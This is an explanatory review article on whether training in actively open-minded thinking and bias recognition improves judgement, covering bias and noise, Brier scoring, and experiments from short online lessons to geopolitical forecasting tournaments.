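# Does Training in Open-Minded Thinking and Bias Recognition Improve Judgement?

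## The claim: better thinking habits make better judges

Psychologists who study decisions use "judgement" to mean an estimate, forecast or assessment made when the answer is uncertain. A doctor judges what is causing a fever, an underwriter judges what premium to charge, and an intelligence analyst judges how likely a coup is. Around 1970, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began to catalogue the systematic mistakes, or biases, that people make in such tasks, and researchers have since asked whether teaching can reduce them. Teaching meant to reduce one or more biases is called debiasing training. Some of it warns people about particular mistakes, and some tries to instil a general habit of looking for reasons one might be wrong, which the psychologist Jonathan Baron named actively open-minded thinking (AOT).

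In *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment* (2021), a book about why competent people disagree so much over the same case, Kahneman, the strategy professor Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein present that habit as a mark of the best judges. One could infer that schools, hospitals and intelligence agencies should teach the habit to get better judgements. That inference rests on several assumptions, and most of the dispute over debiasing training concerns them.

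### Bias, noise and total error

In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *Beyond cognitive biases* (2021), Kahneman explains error in judgement by comparing the mind to a measuring instrument that assigns an object a value on a scale, such as a prison term, a premium in dollars or a rate of inflation. If someone measures the same line many times with a fine ruler, the readings will differ. The average error is the bias, and the scatter of the readings around their own average is the noise. Noise in judgement is unwanted variation between assessments of the same case, whether by different people or by one person at different times. On a rifle range, a bent sight produces bias because it sends every shot to the same wrong place. Shots that scatter widely around the bullseye are noisy. Someone who sees only the back of the target can measure the scatter but not the bias, because they don't know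 where the bullseye is.

Both count towards total error, by a formula that Kahneman traces to the mathematician Gauss:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Noise here is the standard deviation of the judgements. Each error is the bias plus that judgement's deviation from the average judgement. Squaring this sum gives the bias squared, the deviation squared and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero because deviations from an average sum to zero, so the mean squared error is the bias squared plus the noise squared.

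Suppose the right premium for a risk is 100, and two underwriters quote 107 and 99. Their average is 103, so the bias is 3. Each quote is 4 away from that average, so the noise is 4. The errors are 7 and −1, so the mean squared error is (49 + 1)/2 = 25, which equals 3² + 4². Removing all the bias would change the quotes to 104 and 96 and reduce the mean squared error to 16. In this example, halving the noise without changing the bias would reduce the error more, to 13, with quotes of 105 and 101.

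This sum matters when evaluating a training course. If a course removed the bias entirely but raised the noise from 4 to 5, perhaps because some students overcorrected while others ignored the lesson, the mean squared error would still be 25. An experimenter who looked only at the average answer would miss the added noise and report that the course had succeeded completely.

The noise in real organisations is large. Kahneman recalls that executives at an insurance company expected two of their underwriters to differ by about 10% on the same case, but the measured difference was 52%. In a study of 208 American federal judges who read the same 16 cases, the average sentence was seven years, and two judges picked at random would differ by about four years. Some of this variation comes from biases that differ from person to person, as when one judge is hard on fraud and another on violence. Training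 that weakened these biases could therefore reduce noise even in a group whose errors cancelled out.

### How experiments keep score

Forecasts of events need a different measure, since an event either happens or does not. The usual one is the Brier score, which takes the squared gap between each possible answer's stated probability and the result (1 if it happened, 0 if not) and adds these up. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance also gives a 10% chance that it won't happen. If it doesn't happen, both gaps are 0.9 and the score is 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62. A forecaster who said 60% would score 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72. If the event does happen, the scores are 0.02 and 0.32, so the more confident forecaster does better by 0.30 when right but worse by 0.90 when wrong.

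Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove right, and overconfidence is confidence above that share. If a forecaster gives each of many events a 90% chance and only 60% of them occur, the average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 1.62, or 0.66. Saying 60% each time would have lowered it to 0.48. The forecaster would have improved the score without knowing anything more about the world, only by dropping confidence that the record did not justify.

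Transfer means applying what someone learned to tasks they did not practise. Near transfer is to similar tasks, and far transfer is to different subjects and settings. Retention is how much of a training effect remains after a delay. Training does not automatically produce either transfer or retention. In AFT's *Ask the Cognitive Scientist*, an article for teachers, the psychologist Daniel Willingham reports that tests of transfer from thinking-skills curricula found either no gains or modest ones that faded quickly.

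To compare studies that use different tests, researchers report a standardised effect size, written *d* or *g*, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores within the groups. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.8 puts the average trained person above roughly 79% of untrained people. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning* (Bishop et al., 2026) reports effects larger than 0.8 in reducing some biases, lasting up to 16 months after a one-semester class, and describes effects of this size as well above the norm for this kind of research.

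### What actively open-minded thinking is

In *Why teach thinking?*, Baron (1993) divides thinking on any subject into search and inference. People search for possibilities (candidate answers to the question), evidence (whatever bears on how strong each possibility is) and goals (the standards by which they evaluate the possibilities). For someone buying a car, the possibilities are the cars available, the goals include price, reliability and looks, and the evidence comes from magazines, test drives, dealers and friends. In inference, the buyer uses the evidence to rate each car against the goals.

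People tend to favour the possibility they already find strongest, both when they look for evidence and when they weigh it. Baron calls this myside bias. The favoured possibility can be unflattering, and a depressed person may read every setback as proof of personal fault. Confirmation bias, which is closely related, means testing a hypothesis or interpreting evidence in ways that favour that hypothesis, and many researchers use the two names interchangeably. The bias blind spot, the tendency to see oneself as less biased than other people, makes these biases harder to treat because someone who has it will think warnings about bias apply to others.

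There is decent evidence that the one-sidedness comes from how people search for arguments, and that they already know the ones they leave out. Baron cites work by David Perkins, who asked people to list arguments on a policy question, such as whether their state should require the return of glass bottles. They listed far more arguments for their own side, but when Perkins pushed them for more, most of the extra ones were for the other side. In related experiments, researchers told some people to think of reasons their first answer might be right and others to think of reasons it might be wrong. The first instruction changed nothing, presumably because people do that anyway. The second reduced several errors, including extreme confidence in wrong answers and the feeling of having known the outcome all along.

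Baron's remedy is actively open-minded thinking (AOT), which means searching thoroughly and fairly, drawing fair inferences, and being only as confident as the search supports. In Almanac's *Talk About Teaching*, he explains that the thinking must be active because people have to work against wishful thinking and their attachment to the possibilities they favor. Baron (2018) argues in *Individual Mental Abilities vs. the World's Problems* that search is worth continuing while its expected benefit outweighs the time and effort it takes, and that it is a waste of time for people who know that nothing they find could change their minds. He also accepts that people cannot look into everything, and may reasonably hold a view they have never tested if they know it is untested and hold it tentatively.

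Researchers usually measure AOT with a short questionnaire. People rate statements such as "People should take into consideration evidence that goes against their beliefs" from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). Other statements are scored in reverse, such as "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness" and "Intuition is the best guide in making decisions." These items measure what people believe about good thinking, not how they actually think. Baron argues that these beliefs affect how people think, and infers that explaining the value of AOT to people *could* improve their performance. He also concedes that people who search a lot do not necessarily search fairly.

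### The argument for training, in four premises

In a passage quoted in Goodreads' *Noise Quotes*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein write that the best judges have skill at the specific task, intelligence, and a cognitive style "best described as being actively open-minded". The forecasting company Good Judgment quotes a companion sentence, in which they write that judgements are less noisy and less biased when the people making them are well trained, more intelligent and have the right cognitive style. Both sentences describe people who judge well, without promising that a course in open-mindedness will turn a poor judge into a good one. Because the first passage refers to task-specific skill, "well trained" most naturally means competent at the job, as a radiologist is at reading X-rays. Good Judgment adds that the best forecasters are about half as noisy as the rest, which would cut the noise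 term in the error equation to a quarter. However, the company sells training, and the gap could come from talent as easily as from teaching.

Sibony has gone a little further in public. The notes to Behavioral Grooves' *Why Is Noise Worse Than Bias?* (2021) list both AOT and decision hygiene as ways to reduce noise, and list AOT's implications for education among the topics he discussed. Decision hygiene is the book's name for procedures that reduce error without identifying which error is present, such as collecting independent judgements before a discussion. It overlaps with AOT. According to HEC Paris' *HEC Academic Makes Noise with Study on Flaw in Human Judgment*, one item on the book's decision checklist is whether anyone actively sought evidence for the alternatives. Seeking such evidence is also part of AOT, but training has to get people to do it without the checklist.

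To get from these statements to a case for training, one needs four premises:

1. People high in AOT judge better than people low in it.
2. People can learn AOT.
3. People who have learned it use it in real decisions.
4. Using it lowers total error.

The claim that open-minded people judge better comes from the book's description of the best judges. The other claims need their own evidence, and any one of them could be false even if the rest are true. Students might learn the habit but show it only in exams, or they might use it at work without becoming more accurate. The second possibility is plausible because several early attempts to make people consider alternatives narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy by lowering confidence, without raising accuracy. That improves a probability forecast, as the drop from 0.66 to 0.48 showed. But nobody attaches a probability to a premium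 or a prison sentence, so feeling less sure of the number does not reduce its error.

### Do open-minded people judge better?

*The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration* (Haran, Ritov and Mellers, 2013) tests this claim most directly, in three online studies. In the first, 183 Americans saw a screen of mixed objects, such as 47 balls in four colours, for four seconds. They could look again as often as they liked, with the objects rearranged each time. They then named the most common type, said how sure they were, and gave a range that they were 80% confident contained the total number of objects. After four of these tasks, they filled in questionnaires on AOT and three rival traits: need for cognition (enjoying effortful thought), grit, and maximising (wanting the best option where others would settle for a good one).

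People looked 5.7 times on average and picked the right type 72% of the time, close to their own expectation of 69%. Their 80% ranges contained the true total only 52% of the time. Of the four traits, only AOT predicted both how much people searched and how well they did. The effect was small, with AOT scores accounting for about 3% of the variation in correct choices and 8% in accurate ranges. Differences in how much people searched also explained much of it. Once Haran and colleagues allowed for the number of looks, AOT no longer had a detectable link with picking the right type, and its link with accurate ranges shrank.

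The second study assigned 220 new people at random to two, five or eight looks instead of letting them choose, and AOT no longer predicted how well they did. People were correct 61% of the time after two looks, 72% after five and 71% after eight. It seems that the open-minded people in the first study did better because they took more looks, and there was no sign that they got more out of each one. However, people have no strong prior opinions about coloured balls, so the task did not test the part of AOT that Baron cares most about, the fair weighing of unwelcome evidence.

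The third study was closer to ordinary forecasting. Two hundred people predicted the winners of ten American football games from an unnamed past season. They could ask for up to ten facts before each prediction, but asked for about two. The team with the better record won six of the games, and for these, people with higher AOT scores again searched more and made more correct predictions, with AOT accounting for about 4% of the variation. In the other four games, which were upsets, people who gathered more facts did clearly worse. High AOT scorers also tended to do worse on the upsets, but that difference could be chance (p = 0.07).

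This is less damaging to AOT than it may sound, because evidence that is usually reliable will sometimes mislead the people who collected and believed it. But forecasters do not know in advance which games will be upsets. Haran and colleagues analysed the upsets separately, so the gain on the games that favourites won overstates what an open-minded forecaster would gain across all ten games.

The evidence supports a modest version of the premise, that open-minded people judge somewhat better when they can choose how much to search and the evidence mostly points the right way. It doesn't show that making people more open-minded would improve their judgement, because Haran and colleagues measured AOT but never tried to change it. High scorers were also older, enjoyed thinking more, and did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a few problems with tempting wrong answers. The main result of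 the first study held after controlling for age and for that test. A brief personality measure, which included conscientiousness, had no significant link with performance, which counts against the explanation that careful people both search longer and give respectable answers to questionnaires. Some unmeasured trait could still cause both. Even if open-mindedness does improve judgement, a lesson might only teach students to agree with the questionnaire, without making them search any more than before.

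The researchers randomly assigned only the number of looks, and the result suggests an approach other than training. People with five looks did better than people with two, whatever their style of thinking. Requiring everyone to look five times might have captured much of the benefit without changing anyone's habits, which is the basic idea of decision hygiene.

Haran and colleagues cite two courses from 1986 that had improved students' thinking, and say that forecasters should take such courses if they can change forecasting skill. Testing this required training forecasters chosen at random and comparing their scores with those of the other forecasters, as researchers did in a geopolitical forecasting tournament.

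### Kahneman's doubt

Kahneman objects to the premise that people use what they have learned. In 2018 the writer Ben Yagoda set out to rid himself of his biases and interviewed Kahneman for an article in *The Atlantic*, also available as REDEF's *The Cognitive Biases Tricking Your Brain*. Kahneman said he had agreed to meet Yagoda to try to talk him out of it.

Kahneman's argument starts from the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal to someone who has measured them. A person can learn to distrust the impression, which is easy in this case because anyone who knows the illusion recognises the picture. Kahneman thinks biased judgements are similar, except that they have no recognisable sign. In his view, training does not change fast, automatic thinking (his "System 1"). At best it gives slow, deliberate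 thinking ("System 2") a rule to follow, and something must then prompt the person to use it. "Unfortunately, the world doesn't provide cues," he told Yagoda, and in the heat of an argument most people forget the rules anyway.

If Kahneman is right that "the test cues the test-taker", most of the evidence for training is of the wrong kind, including results from tests given two years after a course. The psychologist Richard Nisbett, who has spent much of his career teaching people statistical reasoning, replied in the same article that anyone who does better on a test will also do better in the real world. Longer delays and harder tests cannot settle this disagreement. Researchers need to observe decisions by trained people who do not know that anyone is checking them for bias. *Training to reduce cognitive bias may improve decision making after all* (Sellier, Morewedge and Scopelliti, 2024)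 quotes Kahneman's remark and offers a field experiment of this kind in reply.

Writing *Noise* did not change Kahneman's mind. On the Clearer Thinking podcast in 2021, he said that half a century of studying error had not done much for his own judgement. That is weak evidence, since studying biases differs from practising a remedy for them, and he had told Nisbett that their disagreement was partly one of temperament. In an interview with Frueh (2022), he described the published successes of debiasing as "fairly minor" and said he had more confidence in institutions than in individuals. He also said that a fair amount of the decision hygiene that *Noise* recommends as an alternative was still speculative and needed testing.

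Spencer Greenberg, who hosts the podcast, said that to correct a bias, a person has to notice a situation where it might arise, care enough to act, know a better strategy, and carry it out properly. A lesson can teach the strategy and provide some practice at it. Kahneman's doubt is mostly about whether people will notice. That may also explain the one thing he was willing to recommend for schools when Alliance for Decision Education's *Deciding, Fast and Slow* asked him in 2023. He said children should learn to slow down when they are getting excited or are about to make a mistake. They can do that without knowing the names of any biases, but they still have to notice when to slow down.

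## A one-hour lesson in actively open-minded thinking

People have to be able to learn AOT before it matters whether they notice when to use it. *The Use of Alternative Reasons in Probabilistic Judgments* tests most directly whether they can. For that paper, Burcu Gürçay, then a doctoral student of Baron's, worked with him on a lesson that adults could take online in about an hour, without a teacher. Earlier AOT courses had taken weeks or months and needed an instructor, and Gürçay and Baron knew of none that had been tested on adults.

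### Sixteen lessons on the other side of the case

Perkins, whose work on one-sided arguments Baron cites, ran one of those earlier courses in the mid-1980s with Barbara Bushey and Michael Faraday. *Learning to reason* (Perkins, 2019), a report that dates from 1986, describes the course. Thirty-seven students at three high schools took 16 lessons of about an hour each over four weeks. The instructors urged them to think of many reasons, warned them about myside bias, and had them practise writing reasons against their own positions. Students also learned to check whether reasons were true, relevant to the conclusion and complete as a set.

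Before and after the course, students read a question about a current issue, gave a quick yes or no answer, and wrote down every thought they had about it. Judges counted the arguments without knowing which answers came from before the course. Arguments for the other side rose from 1.2 to 2.3 per student, while arguments for the student's own side rose from 2.6 to 3.0, a change that could be due to chance.

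A debate class of 33 students changed in the opposite way over two semesters. Their arguments for their own side rose from 2.7 to 3.7, while their arguments for the other side stayed at 0.5. This is surprising because their teachers stressed both sides of each issue, and debaters may have to argue either side in a match. Being able to argue for any position did not seem to make these students look for objections to their own views.

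Perkins had no comparison group that took the tests without any course, so practice could explain part of the gain. It is unlikely to explain all of it, since the debaters also took a test twice and did not improve in this respect. A bigger worry is that simply asking students for reasons on both sides produced about the same gain as 16 lessons. When the researchers did this with 20 other high-school students, the average number of arguments for the other side rose from 0.8 to 2.0. In one-to-one interviews with another 20 students, repeated general prompts added an average of 4.9.

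The course did get students to give arguments for the other side without being explicitly asked, which is useful because in most situations no one asks. But they did so in class, on a test much like the one they had taken a month earlier, and Perkins did not check whether they kept it up elsewhere. Having more arguments also didn't change many minds. Only three of the 20 students interviewed reversed their position, and of those who kept theirs, four became more confident and one became less confident. Baron, Badgio and Gaskins, whose 1986 work Haran and colleagues also cite, were concerned with a related weakness in students, the tendency to answer on impulse instead of reflecting.

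### Twenty questions, answered twice

Gürçay and Baron's online lesson explained AOT and its vocabulary, then myside bias and how to avoid it, and ended with an exercise. One practice question was how government agencies should handle the manufacture and distribution of vitamins and nutritional supplements. Another was whether Brazil, Canada or Russia has the most forest (the answer is Russia). Someone who thinks of the Amazon and picks Brazil might remember how large Russia is and how much of Siberia is forest if they look for a reason to doubt their choice.

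The participants were adults aged 18 to 76, with a median age of 45. They answered 20 factual questions with three options each, gave a probability for every option, and wrote down their reasons. They answered the questions again later. The 51 people in the training group took the lesson between the two rounds, and the 60 in the control group did not. Gürçay and Baron give the total as 131, which leaves 20 people unaccounted for. That could matter if people who disliked the lesson dropped out, because those who remained would be unusually willing to make an effort.

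The researchers measured AOT in two ways. One was the usual questionnaire of beliefs about good thinking. The other scored the reasons people wrote. People earned a point for each reason against their favourite option or for a different option, and nothing for reasons that supported their favourite. In the forest question, someone who preferred Brazil would earn a point for writing "Russia is the largest country".

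The table compares how the trained group changed between rounds with how the control group changed.

| What Gürçay and Baron measured | Trained group compared with control group |
|---|---|
| Reasons against the favoured answer | Larger increase |
| Agreement with AOT beliefs | Larger increase |
| Confidence in the favoured answer minus share correct | Larger reduction |
| Overconfidence based on all three probabilities | Larger reduction, but could be chance |
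| Brier score on all questions | More improvement, but could be chance |
| Brier score when people did not know the answer | More improvement |
| Brier score when people knew the answer | Less improvement, but could be chance |

This is decent evidence that an hour is enough to change what people write when asked for their reasons. The evidence that it improves accuracy is weaker. Trained people improved on the questions where they did not know the answer, but the improvement over all 20 questions was too small to rule out chance. The exercise also used a three-option factual question like those on the test, so the experiment shows at best near transfer, meaning improvement on tasks similar to the training. It did not test long-term retention, because there was no long delay between the lesson and the second round.

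### When lower confidence pays

The split between known and unknown answers follows from how the Brier score is calculated. Suppose someone gives three options probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%. If the 80% option is right, the score is 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.06. If one of the 10% options is right, the score is 0.8² + 0.9² + 0.1² = 1.46.

Now suppose this person thinks of some reasons for the other options and moves to 50%, 30% and 20%. Lower confidence in the favourite improves the score by 0.68 if the second option is right (from 1.46 to 0.78) and by 0.48 if the third is (from 1.46 to 0.98). If the favourite is right, it worsens the score by 0.32 (from 0.06 to 0.38).

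If the second option is right in three out of five cases where the favourite is wrong, the change lowers the score in those cases by an average of 0.60. It then lowers the average score across all questions only if the favourite is right less than about 65% of the time. On easy questions, a person who thinks of objections and takes them seriously will usually get a worse score than someone who never considers them.

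People can also lower their confidence too far. In the first round, participants' average confidence in their favourite answers was 11 percentage points higher than the share they got right. Someone who was always 80% confident, and overconfident by that much, would be right 69% of the time and have an average score of 0.49. Dropping to 70%, with 15% on each of the other options, would improve the score slightly, to 0.48. Dropping to 50%, with 30% and 20% on the others, would worsen it to 0.53. Since even the right adjustment improves the score so little, it is not surprising that the overall improvement was hard to detect.

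The same arithmetic weakens the most encouraging accuracy result. Gürçay and Baron seem to have counted people as knowing the answer when the option they favoured was correct. If so, almost any loss of confidence would improve scores on the "unknown" questions, and a lesson that only told people to be less sure of themselves could have produced the same pattern. Better evidence of improved thinking would be a clear gain over all the questions, or a tendency to move probability towards the right alternative when the first answer was wrong and leave it unchanged when the first answer was right.

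Gürçay's dissertation, *The Use Of Alternative Reasons In Probabilistic Judgment* (2018), largely accepts this explanation and concludes that considering alternative reasons improves accuracy by reducing overconfidence. The experiment with the 20 questions was the last of seven. The sixth tested the first version of the lesson and found no improvement in accuracy. The second version may have been better, or its result may have been due to chance. Finding out would require repeating the experiment.

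Two other studies in the dissertation had people consider alternative reasons without the lesson. In the fourth study, people wrote more of these reasons, became slightly less overconfident, and were more accurate on questions whose answers they did not know. In the fifth, people had to estimate a number, and considering alternatives did not make them more accurate or less overconfident. This result matters for the argument in *Noise* because insurance premiums and prison terms are also numerical judgments.

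Hu and Simmons (2022) cite earlier experiments in which such instructions did raise accuracy, so one null result is not conclusive. But people given an instruction with the task do not have to remember a lesson.

In *The use of alternative reasons in probabilistic judgment*, Baron and Gürçay-Morris (2023) later reported three studies, the last of which appears to be the same training experiment. In their summary, they credit the lesson with more open-minded beliefs, more alternative reasons and less overconfidence, and do not mention a gain in accuracy. That is a sensible way to state the result. Lower overconfidence has some value even without a gain in accuracy, because people who know they might be wrong have a reason to check before acting.

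### A short message about five pitfalls

Other researchers have tried to raise AOT much faster. Biddlestone, Maertens and colleagues (2023), in *Teach a Person to Think*, describe their method as inoculation, meaning that they warn people about a weakness in their thinking before they meet misinformation that exploits it. Dolan (2025), in *A simple cognitive vaccine can make you more resistant to misinformation*, reports on two experiments with such a warning, published in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*.

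The message names five pitfalls:

- being overconfident in one's position;
- failing to consider alternatives;
- feeling sure that one understands a position until someone asks for an explanation;
- looking only for supporting evidence;
- reading all evidence as support.

The first experiment included 462 Americans recruited through Reddit, and the second included 464 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants were randomly assigned to read the message or to be in a control group, which read nothing in the first experiment and sorted words in the second. Everyone then filled in questionnaires and judged whether news headlines were real or fake.

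In both experiments, people who read the message scored higher on AOT and were better at telling real headlines from fake ones. In the first experiment, they were also less willing to share fake news and believed less in several kinds of conspiracy theory. The effect on conspiracy beliefs was smaller in the second.

Judging headlines is a better test than a questionnaire alone, since people can agree that they should be open-minded and still be unable to spot fake headlines. It is less clear that AOT caused the improvement. According to the published title, the message "indirectly improves" people's ability to tell true news from false. This claim requires that the message affect AOT scores and that AOT, in turn, affect performance on the headlines. Random assignment supports the first link but not the second, because AOT scores were not randomly assigned. Careful readers might have learned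 from the message which questionnaire answers were expected and also examined the headlines more closely. AOT scores would then correlate with performance even if AOT had no effect.

A simpler explanation is the message's warning that some people who produce online content try to manipulate their audience. The message also mentions misinformation by name. Reading this just before a test of fake headlines would probably make people more suspicious, whatever they had learned about searching for evidence. More suspicion alone would make them reject true headlines as well as false ones, so it can't easily explain why they would be better at telling the two apart. Closer attention could explain that, but it might not last beyond the session.

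Other research gives little reason to expect large effects. *Fighting fire with fire*, which Biddlestone also co-wrote, calls the evidence on reducing conspiracy beliefs "modest and mixed" and notes that prompts to think reflectively have had limited effects or worked only in some settings.

### Twelve minutes of guided dialogue

In a newer experiment, *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, Mahjabin and Baten (2026) used a language model as the teacher to try to raise intellectual humility, the recognition that one's beliefs may be wrong and open to revision. Intellectual humility overlaps with AOT but does not require actively searching for evidence on the other side.

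Mahjabin and Baten randomly assigned 400 Americans to one of two kinds of text conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The treatment group's conversation had three four-minute stages, in which participants explained intellectual humility in their own words, applied it to scenarios, and then came up with their own examples. The model answered briefly each time and asked one open question that built on what the person had just written. The control group spent a similar time discussing American health care or firefighters, or debating whether cats are better than dogs.

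The outcome was the average agreement with six statements on a seven-point scale. The treatment group's score rose by 0.26 and the control group's by 0.07, a standardised difference of 0.46. After 14 days, the difference was 0.41 among the 346 people who still had complete data. In the treatment group, 14.5% of people improved by more than measurement error would normally explain, compared with 4.5% in the control group, so most people's scores did not change much.

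An effect that lasts two weeks is a good result for a 12-minute conversation. Mahjabin and Baten note that a five-week philosophy course did not consistently raise intellectual humility, and that a week-long philosophy camp produced no measurable gain. However, the conversation covered much of the same material as the questionnaire. The researchers had instructed the model to teach awareness of the limits of one's knowledge, openness to opposing views, and willingness to revise beliefs given strong evidence. One of the questionnaire's six statements was "I reconsider my opinions when presented with new evidence." Participants had just spent 12 minutes explaining why a sensible person would do that. Their answers two weeks later may reflect greater humility, or only a memory of what humility is supposed to look like.

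Mahjabin and Baten defend their decision not to measure behaviour by pointing out that someone who stays polite in a disagreement may be humble or may just dislike conflict, and that someone who looks for more information may be curious or anxious. They also cite evidence that people with higher scores on such questionnaires seek more information and evaluate arguments better. But that evidence does not come from people whose scores had just risen because of a lesson. The connection might not hold for them, because the lesson may have taught them how to answer the questions without changing how they behave.

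### What rises when a scale score rises

Gürçay and Baron give two reasons to distrust questionnaires about good thinking. People may give the answer that sounds best, or they may believe what they say but lack the self-control to act on it. In their experiment, people who agreed more strongly with actively open-minded thinking did not write noticeably more reasons against their favoured answers. Baron and Gürçay-Morris also report that these two measures were uncorrelated, although training raised both.

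The questionnaire predicted accuracy better than the count of reasons did. In the first round, before any training, people with higher questionnaire scores had better Brier scores (a correlation of −0.31, where negative means more accurate), while the correlation for the count of reasons was only −0.05. In the second round the figures were −0.21 and −0.12. Haran and colleagues had also found that AOT questionnaires predicted how long people searched. People's beliefs about good thinking clearly carry some information about their judgement, at least when nobody has just taught them those beliefs.

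*The Use Of Alternative Reasons In Probabilistic Judgment* suggests that the questionnaire measures a general tendency, while the count of reasons measures what someone does on a particular task. However, the count gives weak reasons the same credit as strong ones. A high count may also partly reflect ignorance, since people with no idea of the answer may find it easy to write something in favour of each option. The count is also open to coaching, because the lesson told people to produce exactly the kind of reasons that would earn points in the second round.

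Perkins had found a similar gap between knowing how to think well and doing it. In the interview study, students first listed advice for thinking about an important decision, and many gave sensible advice, such as considering all viewpoints. Yet those who listed more advice devoted a smaller share of their first arguments to the other side (a correlation of −0.44). With only 20 students, the size of that correlation is unreliable. The students who listed more advice also tended to be more intelligent, and more intelligent students wrote more arguments for their own side. Perkins adds that students may have thought their advice applied to personal decisions and not to public issues. Still, there was no sign that being able to list good advice made students argue more evenly.

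There may also be a social reason for the gap. Stafford's *The costs of being open-minded* describes experiments by Hussein and Wheeler (2024) in which American adults judged people who took concrete steps to learn about an opposing view. Under most conditions, participants thought less of those people for it. Someone who reads the other side's newspaper may lose their friends' approval, a risk they don't take by agreeing on a questionnaire that people should consider the other side. A lesson that makes people value open-mindedness does not remove that risk.

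Changing one's mind can also raise the AOT score that is meant to explain the change. *Just the Facts* (2026) reanalyses an experiment in which people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI system that argued against it. People with higher AOT scores had changed their minds more, but they had filled in the questionnaire about 12 days after the conversation. The paper warns that people who had been persuaded may have described themselves as more open-minded as a result. The same could happen after any lesson that changes someone's opinion on one subject, even if they approach the next subject exactly as they would have before.

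Researchers are working on measures that make it harder to score well just by giving the approved answer. *The Ideological Turing Test* (Brand, Brady and Stafford, 2025) offers a behavioural measure of open-mindedness, which tests whether people can state an opposing view well enough to pass for someone who holds it. *Development and initial validation of a situational judgment test* distinguishes between accepting AOT as a standard for one's own opinions, being disposed to think that way, and using it to judge other people's opinions. Someone could leave a lesson believing firmly in the standard but apply it mainly to people they disagree with. Forecasts of real events avoid much of this difficulty because agreeing with the right statements doesn't improve a Brier score.

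## Training forecasters in a geopolitical tournament

Between 2011 and 2015, thousands of volunteers estimated the probabilities of world events in a tournament sponsored by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the American intelligence services. Five university research groups competed to produce the most accurate forecasts. One of them, the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, also ran experiments on its volunteers. Each year, some volunteers took a lesson of less than an hour before forecasting, and others took none.

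### How the experiment worked

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of the tournament. One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could change their probabilities at any time. The researchers calculated a Brier score for each day a question was open, then averaged over days and questions. Scores could range from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst).

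Volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and had to complete about two hours of psychological and political tests. Their average age was 36, 83% were men, and nearly two thirds had some postgraduate education. Those who answered enough questions received $150 in the first year and $250 in the second, regardless of their accuracy. Leader boards showed the best scores in each group.

In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 people to nine groups. The groups combined three training conditions (none, scenario or probability) with three ways of working (alone, alone but able to see the spread of other people's forecasts, or in a team of up to 25). Only 7% dropped out.

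### What the lesson taught

Scenario training resembled the training that intelligence analysts already receive. It taught people to imagine more possible futures, question their assumptions, and check that their probabilities for competing outcomes did not add up to more than 100%. Probability training taught people to start from a base rate, which is how often something happens in a group of comparable cases (a reference class or comparison class). It also taught them to average estimates from polls, models and expert panels, to extend past trends, and to watch for overconfidence, confirmation bias and neglect of base rates.

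*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016), which covers all four years of the tournament, uses Iraq to illustrate base rates. Before the 2003 invasion, American intelligence agencies were highly confident that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. At the time, about 13% of the world's countries had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, as did 3 of the 18 countries in the Middle East (17%). An analyst who started from either figure would have needed strong evidence to end up near certainty. Chang and colleagues say there is no record that the analysts considered such a base rate.

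The researchers revised the lesson every year. In the second year, they merged the two versions and added graphics and more quizzes. In the third, they added a section on politics, which covered powerful people and what they want, the rules of institutions, other perspectives, and unlikely shocks. They also changed the acronym that summarised the lesson, replacing "predictable biases" with a reminder to review past forecasts. The fourth year's lesson was much the same, but advised people to decide how much effort each question deserved.

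Only some of this training is in AOT. Questioning assumptions and resisting confirmation bias are part of AOT, but someone can look up a base rate without considering why they might be wrong. The experiment therefore tests a mixture of training in open-mindedness and applied statistics.

### The effect in each year

The table shows average Brier scores for people who worked alone, as Chang and colleagues report them.

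| Year | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% (probability training), 11% (scenario training) |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

None of these differences is likely to be due to chance. The standardised effect was about 0.5 in the first year, 0.6 in the second, and 0.3 in the third and fourth. That is a good result for an hour's teaching, especially as forecasting continued for at least eight months after the lesson. However, forecasters could return to the lesson whenever they liked, so this was not a pure test of retention.

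Chang and colleagues included only people who answered more than 30 questions in a year, which may have made training look better than it was. Trained people tended to answer fewer questions in the first year, so the rule may have excluded more of the half-hearted forecasters from the trained groups. It left 152 untrained people, but only 119 with probability training and 113 with scenario training. These exclusions are unlikely to explain the whole effect, since Mellers and colleagues also found a clear benefit in the first year when they analysed nearly all 1,593 people. They also found that probability training did better than scenario training.

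The benefit was less certain for newcomers. In the third year, training improved returning forecasters' scores by 9%, but newcomers' scores by only 3%, which could be due to chance. Returning forecasters in the trained group had probably seen more than one version of the lesson. Those who found the lesson useful may also have been more likely to return.

### Which parts of the lesson helped

In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which parts of the lesson they had used to explain a forecast. Their forecasts were more accurate than usual when they cited comparison classes, but less accurate when they cited other perspectives, which is probably the part closest to AOT.

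Because people chose the labels themselves, the labels support only weak conclusions. Skilled forecasters may have preferred comparison classes, and people may have looked for other perspectives mostly when they were already struggling.

 Only an experiment that taught one part at a time could show which part worked.

The tournament also gives mixed evidence on whether open-minded people forecast better. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), a study of 743 participants from the first two years, lists open-mindedness, cognitive ability and political knowledge among the predictors of accuracy. But Chang and colleagues found no clear link between AOT questionnaire scores and accuracy in any of the four years. Skill with numbers predicted accuracy much more consistently.

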